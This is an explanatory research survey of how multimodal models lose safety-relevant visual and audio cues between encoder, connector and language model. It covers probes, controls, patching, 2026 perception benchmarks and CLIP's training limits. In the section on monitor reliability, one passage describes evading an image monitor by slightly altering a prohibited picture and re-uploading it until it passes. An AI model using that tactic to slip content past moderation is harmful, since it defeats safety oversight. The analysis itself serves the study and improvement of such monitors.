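# Where multimodal models lose safety-relevant perceptual information

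## How do images, audio and video reach the language model, and how is a loss located?

A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video together with text and answers in text. Companies use such models to moderate uploaded images, watch camera feeds for hazards and grade other models' outputs. Most of these models pair a language model, trained on text, with a second network that converts pixels or sound into numbers. Those that handle images are called vision-language models.

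Suppose a company uses one of these models to check photographs against a written policy that forbids weapons. A user uploads a picture of a crowded kitchen table with a small pistol between the plates, and the model labels it "safe". This kind of error is common. To study it, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built 1,510 pairs of images in *SafetyPairs*. They took an image that broke a policy, used an image-editing model to remove only the offending feature, and asked eight vision-language models of that period to judge both versions. When a model misjudged a pair, it most often called both versions safe.

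The verdict alone does not show why the model answered "safe". The numbers passed to the language model may have contained no trace of the pistol, in which case a larger language model would do no better. Or the trace may have been there and the model still answered "safe". These faults need different repairs, so researchers have developed ways to test each stage of the model separately.

### From pixels to an answer

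A network called the encoder converts pixels or sound into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). A few layers called the connector, also called a projector or adapter, map these vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then processes the mapped vectors together with the question and generates the answer.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put this into notation that fits most current designs. The encoder E turns an image x into n vectors, V = E(x). The connector P maps each of them to a vector of the size that the language model expects, Z = P(V). The language model f then assigns each possible answer a to the question q the probability

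p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)]),

where emb(q) stands for the word vectors of the question and the semicolon for placing one sequence after the other. The language model thus processes the picture as if it were a run of words at the start of the prompt. In their largest system the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable weights), the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Some other designs use a connector called a Q-Former, which condenses the encoder's vectors into a smaller, fixed number.

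A typical vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and produces one vector for each. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. If the connector passes them on one for one, the language model receives 576 visual tokens. A pistol 28 pixels long and 14 pixels tall touches two to six patches, depending on how it lines up with the grid, and six patches are about 1% of the picture. Many systems also merge neighbouring patches to save computation. In Lee and colleagues' system, one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the whole pistol could fall inside a single token.

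Similarly, an audio encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, each for a short slice of time, and a connector passes them to the language model. With video, the system usually samples frames first and discards the rest, so an event that falls between two sampled frames never reaches the encoder. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examined an encoder that processes the sampled frames in pairs.

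### Where a cue can go missing

Information is safety-relevant when changing it changes the correct verdict. The editing step in Helbling and colleagues' work applies this definition by removing only the blood or the weapon, which changes the label from unsafe to safe. These cues are often small, brief or quiet, such as a pistol that covers 1% of a photograph, a half-second shove in an hour of footage, or a frightened tone beneath calm words. A model can therefore describe nearly everything in such an input correctly and still get the verdict wrong.

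The two versions of a picture are nearly identical, so their encoder vectors are too. Helbling and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Their edited pairs were more similar than the closest pairs of safe and unsafe images in an older dataset, and the more similar a pair was, the more often the model LLaVA-1.5 misjudged it. The loss may therefore occur in the encoder, but these results don't prove it, because two nearly parallel vectors can still differ in the one direction that a classifier needs.

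We can use the notation above to define three possible faults. The cue is *not encoded* if V is the same with and without the pistol. It is *lost in the connector* if V differs between the two pictures but Z does not. It is *received but unused* if Z differs but the answer does not reflect the difference. Real losses are usually partial, and one model can have all three faults at once.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) classify failures a little differently for tone of voice. They group encoder and connector failures together and divide failures inside the language model into those where its internal state carries the wrong category and those where the state carries the right one but the answer does not follow it. This finer division is useful where the tools can support it, because a model that mistakes anger for joy needs a different remedy from one whose internal state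 clearly represents anger but whose reply does not reflect it.

### What a later stage can and cannot do

Information theory sets a limit on repairs further down the line. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether a pistol is present, and X the input. The mutual information I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty H(Y). For a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely either way, H(Y) is one bit. The encoder computes V from X alone, and the connector computes Z from V alone. The data-processing inequality then gives

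I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;X).

No computation on V can add to the information V contains about Y. If the encoder produces identical vectors for the table with the pistol and the table without it, a language model of any size is equally likely to call either one unsafe. The model can still guess from the wording of the question and general knowledge about kitchen tables (strictly, the inequality holds with the question fixed). Such guesses reflect what is usual, so they are a poor basis for a monitor, which is meant to catch unusual cases.

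The inequality has a catch, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, set out with the example of encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in full, in the sense of mutual information, because unlimited computation would recover them. A reader without the key learns nothing. They therefore define usable information relative to a restricted family F of predictors:

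I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y | nothing) − H_F(Y | X).

Here H_F is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach. Decryption raises the amount of information the family can use. An encoder does too, because a simple classifier can extract very little from raw pixels but a great deal from good features. Processing can make information easier to extract, but it cannot create any.

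*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict each token's position in the image. The classifiers could read position in the early encoder layers, but mostly not in the last ones or at the start of the language model. Their accuracy then rose steeply, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the order of the tokens in the sequence also contains position. The language model appears to work out the rows from that order, using the four corners of the image as anchors. A researcher who had tested only the last encoder layer would have wrongly reported position as lost.

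### Probes and their controls

To find out what information a stage contains, researchers train a probe. They run several thousand labelled images through the model, save the vectors at one point, train a small classifier to predict the labels from those vectors, and test it on images that weren't used in training. The model stays frozen throughout. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector h by a matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into probabilities, softmax(Ah + b), so it can do little computation of its own.

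An image yields hundreds of token vectors, but a linear probe takes only one, so the tokens are usually averaged. An attentive probe instead compares each token x_i with a learned query vector q, turns the comparisons into weights α_i that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum Σ α_i x_i. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) explains that linear probes do well on encoders trained to gather the whole image into one summary vector, but do worse on encoders trained to fill in hidden patches, because these leave the information spread over many tokens.

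A probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline: *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. Even a network with random weights passes on a good deal of information that a probe can read, because it scrambles its input without erasing it. The random-initialised control therefore runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder. This control changed the conclusion in a case reported by Peng and Nuchged. On one set of recordings with four equally common emotions, a probe on the audio encoder of Phi-4-multimodal reached at most 52%, about twice the rate of guessing, but the untrained copy scored higher.

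A probe may also have learned the task by itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random labels, so the score measures how much the probe can memorise. They call the gap in accuracy between the real task and this control task selectivity. On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

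*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to images by shuffling the labels at random. The check is weaker for images than for text. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised a word's random label scores better when that word appears in the test set. Test images are new, so memorised labels don't help a probe of any size. Belinkov notes the same difficulty for whole sentences. Shuffling still reveals an uneven mix of labels, which lets a probe beat chance by always predicting the most common one.

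### Blind runs and swapped parts

Probes measure what the vectors contain. To measure how much the image contributes to the answers, researchers use a blind control, in which the same model answers the same questions without the images. Lee and colleagues ran this control on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about figures and photographs on which guessing yields 12.2%. The language model GLM-5.2 with their connector answered 56.8% correctly with the images and 42.3% without them. The images therefore added 14.5 points, whereas a comparison with guessing would have attributed almost 45 points to them.

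That difference is a net figure, since images can help on some questions in a set and hurt on others. On one task, which compares how much light two surfaces reflect, adding the picture lowered the same model's accuracy by 14.1 points. For the test without images, Chandhok and colleagues used Vicuna, the text-only model LLaVA-1.5 was built from, rather than LLaVA-1.5 itself. Vicuna had not been trained on image questions, so its results cannot show what guessing habits LLaVA-1.5 learned from that training.

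Component swaps exchange one part of a model and freeze the others. Lee and colleagues attach one encoder to language models of several sizes, so any difference in score must arise after the encoder. This swap changes both the language model and the connector, because each language model has its own space of word vectors and needs a newly trained connector to match. When the researchers fitted a linear map (with a constant shift) from one model family's word vectors to another's, the error amounted to 77% to 89% of the vectors' squared length.

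Researchers can also swap some of a model's layers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used edited pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an ostrich with three legs. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on such pictures raised its accuracy on a subset of them from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then moved groups of the retrained layers into the original model. The middle layers alone brought accuracy to 24.3%, and the largest gain came with the final 14 to 20 layers. They consider this only a rough indication, because layers from two different models may not be compatible.

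### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An engineer collects 1,000 test photographs, half of which contain a knife, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Measurement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 85% |
| Probe on the connector's output | 80% |
| The model's own answers | 52% |
| Blind control | 50% |

If a probe errs equally often in both directions, an accuracy of 85% corresponds to 0.39 bits of information out of a possible one, and 80% corresponds to 0.28. These are minimum values because of the data-processing inequality, so the encoder's output holds at least 0.39 bits about the knife and the connector's output holds at least 0.28. The model's answers contain about 0.001 bits. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the engineer cannot tell 52% from the blind score. Most of the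 loss in this model belongs in the category "received but unused".

The table is weaker evidence about the other steps. The five-point drop between encoder and connector may be a real loss, or the connector may have rearranged the information so that a linear probe detects it less well. The 15 points missing at the encoder may come from wrong labels or a weak probe. The probe may also have learned to recognise kitchens, where knives are common, instead of the knives themselves. Edited pairs like those of Helbling and colleagues are the best protection against that.

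The 52% score could also reflect a badly placed threshold rather than lost information. A model that answers "no" to every question scores 50% on this set, even if its probability for "yes" rises slightly whenever a knife is present, which would mean the information reached the output. Helbling and colleagues tested for this by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across all thresholds, and their edited images generally remained harder than ordinary ones.

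Without the connector row, the engineer could not have told a faulty connector from a faulty language model. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), which asks models to transcribe coloured grids, compares a probe placed before the connector with the final text. A gap between the two shows that something after the encoder fails, but not whether it is the connector or the language model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) has the same limit, because its probes also stop before the connector. It took 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL's answers hardly changed when the image was altered, and trained probes on the encoders of six models to tell altered images from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, which exceeded the share of changed answers by 66 to 71 percentage points in every model. The paper describes the path from encoder to output as silent on these samples, but detecting that an image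 has changed is a different task from reading the detail that the question is about.

Measurements on a real video model are close to the figures in the invented table. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* probed for the direction of time in a clip. Accuracy was 73.1% at the encoder, 71.3% after the connector, 66% to 68% in the early layers of the language model and 51% to 53% in the late ones. The probes before the language model received the whole sequence of frame pairs, while those inside it received a different kind of summary, so the accuracies before and inside the language model are not directly comparable. Those in its early and late layers are. The paper leaves open whether a nonlinear probe would still find the direction of time in the late layers.

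### When a probe succeeds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how work with probes between 2016 and 2019 found many facts present in language models' internal states. The presence of a fact is weak evidence that the model uses it. As Belinkov stresses, the model and the probe learn separately. The probe's success shows that the vectors correlate with a property, but not that the model's answer depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with synthetic tasks for which a given property was of no use, and probes could still extract the property with high accuracy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by intervening in the model.

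The logit lens stays closer to the model's own machinery than a probe does, because it needs no training. In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of its final state and a stored vector u for each word, which gives that word's score, or logit. The logit lens applies this step early, computing u · h for each word, where h is the state from a middle layer. A high score for "pistol" at the position of a visual token suggests that information about the pistol is present there.

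The logit lens can mislead because middle layers may not use the same coordinates as the last one. Lee and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a dog on grass. In the early layers it returned "grass" even for the patches that showed the dog, and "dog" began to win only in the middle layers, which suggested that the language model built up the object gradually. They then tried a Jacobian lens, which calculates how a small change in h would alter the word's final score. Under this lens the dog patches read as "dog" from layer 12. A linear probe on the connector's output supported the Jacobian lens result. It separated object from background with an AUC of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03. With smaller language models from the Qwen3 family, however, the Jacobian lens was weak and the logit lens did better in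 the late layers, so results from either lens should be checked with a second method.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ only in one fact, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues did this with 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones, although probes could often recover the edited count from the middle of the network. The researchers copied the state at the last position of the prompt from the edited run into the normal run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the score of the edited count rose relative to that of the familiar count. The relative score hardly changed through the middle layers. The mean shift rose from 0.067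 to 0.223 across layer 27 of 36 and reached 0.301 at the final layer.

At the final layer the copied state completely determines the answer, so 0.301 is the edit's entire effect on the output. About three quarters of that effect is present after layer 27. The effect is flat before then, but the patch replaces a single position and leaves the visual tokens unchanged. It therefore shows only when the count reaches the position where the answer forms, and the count may have influenced computation elsewhere in the network earlier.

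*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) used causal tracing, a method related to patching, inside vision encoders. It found that the tokens with the strongest effect on the answer often lay outside the region that the question was about. Encoder layers exchange information between image patches, so information about a pistol may sit in a token that covers a plate. An experiment that blanks only the tokens covering the pistol could leave that information intact.

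### When a probe fails

A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) used scenes of 384 by 384 pixels, each with one 14-pixel target shape among 10 to 50 distractors. The probe had to identify the target's colour and shape, and an answer counted only if the probe was also right on a second version of the scene with a different target. Guessing succeeds 2.8% of the time. All the probes used the output of the same frozen encoder, SigLIP. A probe on the averaged tokens scored 3.5%, an attentive probe 93.5%, and a probe given the target's true location 99.3%. When the target was the only shape in the scene, every probe scored at least 99.6%.

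Averaging explains the collapse, because if an edit shifts M of N tokens by an average amount d, the mean of all the tokens shifts by only (M/N) × d. A pistol on 6 of 576 tokens shifts the mean by about 1% of d, and every plate and cup on the table shifts it too. The differences between probes were smaller on real photographs. When the task was to give the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, averaging scored 4.3%, the attentive probe 17.0% and the probe given the true location 33.0%, against 2.3% from the question alone. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the 33.0% ceiling largely to noisy labels. Even so, the attentive probe recovered only about half of what the tokens were shown to hold.

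The same problem can distort the diagnosis of a whole model. Chandhok and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5 could identify whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. A probe on the averaged encoder vectors was right 50% of the time, and so was a probe after the connector. The model's own answers were right 63% of the time, and 74% with a larger language model behind the same encoder. The text-only control scored 25.6%, against 25% for guessing. They conclude that the encoder loses the spatial information and that the language model's training makes up for part of the loss.

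The data-processing inequality rules out that conclusion. The answers could draw only on the question and the encoder's vectors, and the question alone gave almost no help. The vectors must therefore contain enough information to support 74% accuracy, which the probe failed to extract. One likely reason is that averaging discards the layout of the tokens. Another is that the probe never received the question. Someone who can tell a vertical arrangement from a horizontal one, but does not know which object the question names first, would also be right half the time.

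## How well do the strongest models see in 2026?

In 2026 the best models scored below 60% on one test of visual perception and above 95% on another. The tests differ in how their questions were selected, what counts as correct and which models were tested. Together the scores show which kinds of seeing are still unreliable, but neither can tell a company how often its own monitor would make mistakes.

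### Strong skills and weak ones

Most multimodal benchmarks mix perception with knowledge and reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which one failed. Zichao Lin and colleagues released PerceptionBench in July 2026 to separate these abilities. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they started from mistakes models made on existing benchmarks, traced these to individual perceptual skills, and wrote questions that each target one skill. Independent human reviewers then checked the questions. The finished benchmark has 3,000 questions covering ten skills, with short open-ended answers.

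*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu et al., 2026) reproduces the public leaderboard as it stood on 21 September 2026. None of the sixteen models listed reached 60%. The table compares the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked seventh.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 76.7% | 50.6% |
| Visual relations | 69.7% | 53.6% |
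| Comparison | 67.0% | 54.8% |
| Counting | 62.4% | 43.6% |
| Attributes | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| Contextual integration | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Fine-grained recognition | 55.9% | 51.7% |
| Depth and 3D | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Reading text | 54.9% | 59.6% |
| Perception-related hallucination | 26.9% | 50.6% |
| Overall | 59.7% | 52.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score of all sixteen models on six skills. On hallucination, which means reporting something the picture does not show, it had the lowest score of the top eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest of those eight and still failed about half the questions. A company that chose its monitor by overall score would therefore pick the worst of the eight on this skill. Hallucination can be as dangerous as overlooking an object, because a monitor that reports a guard rail where there is none misses a hazard, as does one that overlooks a knife.

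GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is not on that leaderboard, but Su and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, HumanSightBench. They included a question only if three adults, working separately with 60 seconds and the ability to zoom in, all gave the verified answer. Su and colleagues also removed questions that someone could answer from the text alone, and then those that models already solved reliably. Eight models tried each of the remaining 2,876 questions three times and got credit if at least one answer was correct.

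Even under that lenient rule, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight, solved only 65.6% of the questions. It solved 83.4% of those on fine-grained discrimination and 82.5% of those on shapes and charts, but 58.0% of those on reading text and 27.5% of those on counting. Grounding, the category that includes counting, was the weakest for every model. Before they updated the GPT-6 Astra results, Su and colleagues found 461 questions (16.0% of the set) that no model had solved on any try, including 61.8% of the counting questions.

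In one of the published failures, a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. They gave a word one would expect in a speech bubble instead of the one on the page, which researchers call following a language prior. People often misspell banned words to get them past a filter, so a moderation model that makes this kind of error could report the wrong text with no sign that it had misread it.

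The other picture shows coloured rings, 106 of which match a marked one. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. It's hard to see how three reviewers counted 106 rings within a minute, and part of the gap on counting may come from questions that are tedious for people too. We can't tell from either example whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model failed to use it.

### Where models beat people

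People do not always see better than models. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a picture, described how one object in it would move, and asked a multiple-choice question about the resulting layout. Some questions are about order, such as which of two objects would be closer, and others are about a threshold, such as whether one object would be within a set distance of another.

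At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 89.9% of questions about photographs of tabletops taken from videos of robots at work. People answered 77.2% correctly, and guessing yields 37.6%. The model's lead was widest on the threshold questions, where even at its lowest effort it scored 85.6%, compared with 71.3% for people. On questions about order and relative position, the model scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. Two participants said that judging centimetres from a single image felt unnatural.

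Some of the human errors had little to do with sight. People were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same after the move, but on only 68.5% of those whose answer changed, because they tended to answer as if nothing had moved. The comparison is also rough, because the 403 human answers came from twelve volunteers in the researchers' laboratory and GPT-6 Astra answered half of the questions. The robot videos are also public, so the model may have trained on them.

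In simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2%. The difference could be chance, since the human score rests on 120 answers and has a 95% interval of 55.3% to 72.2%. The model's fall of about 30 points from tabletops to rooms is less likely to be chance. It was concentrated on questions that depend on distances, while accuracy on left and right stayed above 90%. Showing the models the room after the move did not help, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to estimate distances from the picture, not to imagine the motion. They suspect that the rooms are harder because the moving objects take up less of the image and the distances are closer to the thresholds. A model can beat people at judging distance in one setting and do poorly at it in another, so a benchmark result may not carry over to a factory floor.

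### Easy questions, asked again

The scores above 95% come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Google published on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts, some with images and some with text alone, that most people can answer easily. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

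Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time. They were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try (pass@1), and all five scored 100% with credit for any success in four (family pass@4). The strictest measure, family pass^4, gives credit only when a model succeeds consistently across repeated runs and related variants. On that measure the five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored highest. Across all 18 models, family pass^4 was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than family pass@4.

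Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason longer before answering helped far less on these questions than on text and symbols. It also helped little on FlowBench's photographs, where moving GPT-6 Astra from its lowest to its highest effort added 1.5 points, though the same change added 5.6 points in the simulated rooms.

One explanation is that the visual tokens lack the detail, in which case the data-processing inequality implies that no amount of reasoning can restore it. Another explanation that fits equally well is that the tokens contain the detail, but the model starts by writing a mistaken description and then reasons at length from it. Kelly and colleagues measured only the answers, so their results cannot distinguish between the two.

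### How 60% and 95% can both be right

Much of the gap between the scores comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate seed question to five models, four times each, and kept it if any model got it wrong even once. A question that the models answered correctly 19 times out of 20 could therefore enter the exam. PerceptionBench started from known failures, and HumanSightBench dropped questions that models had mastered, so both contain a much larger share of questions that models get wrong.

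The choice of tasks can lower scores further. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is an extreme case, with 17 kinds of task, such as counting the separate regions in a figure. Three people averaged 96.1% on them, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

The selection of questions can also change how models rank. GPT-5.6 Sol beat an open model, Kimi K2.6, by at least 13 points on eight of PerceptionBench's ten skills, but lost to it on HumanSightBench, 37.2% to 42.2%. Su and colleagues do not name the models they used to screen out easy questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, the screening removed questions it could solve and lowered its score in particular.

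The exams also differ in what they measure. Humanity's First Exam includes text-only prompts, so its scores of 96% to 98% don't measure vision alone. FlowBench is multiple-choice, and guessing alone earns more than a third of the marks, whereas PerceptionBench and HumanSightBench require the model to produce the answer. Scores based on final answers can also overstate how well a model sees, because a model can misperceive an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in 29% of a leading model's correct answers to questions that combined perception with reasoning.

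Finally, newer models account for some of the difference in scores. On the same HumanSightBench questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%. PerceptionBench's leaderboard, where the top score is 59.7%, includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor its successors. Humanity's First Exam does include GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested on questions its makers had picked in May and June because older models sometimes got them wrong. Scores also depend on a model's setup. An open model with 27 billion parameters matched PerceptionBench's top score after Yao and colleagues trained it to crop and enlarge parts of the image.

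Su and colleagues caution that their scores describe the questions they kept and do not estimate how often models err in everyday use. The same is true of the other exams. A company that wants to know how often its monitor will miss a pistol has to test it on pictures like those the monitor will check, preferably in edited pairs.

### One miss is enough

A monitor usually gets one look at each image and has to act on the result, so the best of several tries is the wrong measure for it. Suppose a model recognises a certain weapon with probability p on each try, independently of the others. It succeeds at least once in three tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)³ and every time with probability p³. If p is 0.8, these are 99.2% and 51.2%. On a benchmark, a grader who knows the answer can pick out the successful try, but nobody does that for a monitor.

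Small error rates also make a miss likely over many images. A monitor that catches each prohibited image with probability 0.98 will let at least one of 100 through with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if its errors are independent. Someone trying to evade the monitor can raise the chance of a miss by altering a picture slightly and uploading it again until a version passes. Consistency across variants would prevent this. Humanity's First Exam measures that consistency with families of harmless questions.

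The same arithmetic applies within a single picture when the verdict depends on several facts. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asks models to describe 1,038 crowded images and lists the essential facts for each, about four on average. A description that misses any one of them scores zero. A model that gets each of four facts right 95% of the time, independently, will get all four right only 81% of the time. The best of 25 models scored 70.1% under this rule, and models often passed the individual checks but failed when they had to pass all of them. These scores may overstate how well the models see, because Wei and colleagues discarded images on which the three models that drafted the reference descriptions could not agree.

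An operator might respond by running the monitor several times and raising an alarm if any run does. This catches more violations but causes more false alarms, and it works only where the errors vary from run to run, as they did with the rings. Some errors are the same on every run. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which announces a benchmark for intuitive visual understanding, includes a sample question that shows horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they hung slack. Elorian chose the picture as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but a monitor that polled each model three times would have received the same wrong answer nine times.

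## What does the vision encoder discard?

If the encoder had dropped a detail, we would expect the same error on every try, as with the slack chains, because the encoder computes the same vectors each time it processes the same picture. The two main reasons to suspect the encoder are that its training does little to preserve details that captions leave out, and that many systems shrink the picture before the encoder receives it. Shrinking permanently destroys small objects. But the vectors often retain direction and number, even in models that get them wrong.

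### Learning from captions

Open multimodal models typically use CLIP, an encoder OpenAI released in 2021, or a successor such as Google's SigLIP. Developers train these encoders on captioned images from the web, using a method called contrastive training.

Each training step starts with a batch of N images and their captions. The image encoder turns image i into a summary vector u_i, and a separate text encoder turns caption j into a vector v_j. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product u_i · v_j is their cosine similarity. Dividing it by a learned number τ gives a score s_ij for every combination of image and caption. The training step then adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to reduce the loss

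L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)) + log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji)) ].

The first logarithm compares image i's score for its own caption with its scores for all the captions in the batch. The second compares caption i's score for its own image with its scores for all the images. SigLIP instead classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. Its loss is −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j log σ(z_ij(t u_i · v_j + b)), where σ is the logistic function, t and b are learned numbers, and z_ij is 1 for a true match and −1 otherwise.

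Suppose one photograph in the batch shows a dog facing left on a beach, with the caption "our dog at the beach", and the other captions describe weddings, cars and shoes. A vector that encodes "dog" and "beach" is enough to find the right caption, so also encoding the direction the dog faces wouldn't help.

The same point holds in general. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, CLIP's loss is lowest when

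s(x, c) = log[p(c | x) / p(c)] + constant,

where p(c | x) is the probability that image x comes with caption c. The image enters this formula only through the captions people would write for it. If they would write the same captions for two images, the encoder can give both the same vector at no cost. People rarely write which way a dog faces, whether a shelf holds eleven jars or twelve, or exactly where on a table a knife lies.

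This argument shows only that training allows the encoder to drop such details. The encoder may still keep them, because the loss doesn't penalise extra information. The loss also applies to the summary vector, whereas a model like LLaVA-1.5 passes on the individual patch vectors, which may contain more detail.

Results about CLIP's image-text similarity score also don't show what the patch vectors lack, because a multimodal model uses neither that score nor CLIP's text encoder. *Half-truths Break Similarity-based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) added a plausible but false detail to correct captions. CLIP scored the shorter, correct caption higher only 40.6% of the time, and 32.9% when the false detail was a relation between objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, 2025) proved that no CLIP-like joint space can correctly handle any two of the following at once: basic image content, which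 attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations, and negation.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs of images that CLIP encodes alike but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, encodes differently. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. For 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs", they wrote simple questions about the visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

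People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they were right about both images, and random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. A model can do worse than guessing because it fails any pair where it gives the same answer for both images. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored more than 50 points below people.

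The differences fell into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues tested whether better encoders would help by having several match images to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each pattern. The original CLIP solved 19.3% of the pairs, SigLIP 37.8%, and DFN, a CLIP-type encoder trained on filtered data, 39.3%. An encoder with 5 billion parameters solved 33.3%. Larger networks and more data helped mainly with colour and the state of objects. On orientation, CLIP solved two of the 15 pairs and SigLIP solved four.

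These results made the encoder seem the most likely source of the loss, but selecting pairs by their similarity in CLIP gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart, which leaves room for a readable difference. High similarities are also common in CLIP. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found them among generated images in general, and CLIP could still classify those images. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) examined SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose training also compares images with images. In both, many pairs of images from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes. The paper concludes that such similarity distributions do not reliably show that caption training has damaged an encoder's image vectors.

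Tong and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same visual patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with the encoder losing the information. But captions that omit orientation also give a language model little training in connecting visual tokens to words for orientation, which would produce the same correlation.

### Swapping the encoder

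Swapping the encoder is a more direct test. When Tong and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv2 in the original LLaVA, the share of solved pairs rose from 5.5% to 13.4%. A blend of the two with 75% DINOv2 reached 18.7%, but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 81.8 to 75.8. Even 18.7% is below the guessing rate, so part of the gain could come from the model giving different answers for the two images more often, even if those answers are no better than guesses. In the newer LLaVA-1.5, alternating tokens from the two encoders raised the share of solved pairs from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150.

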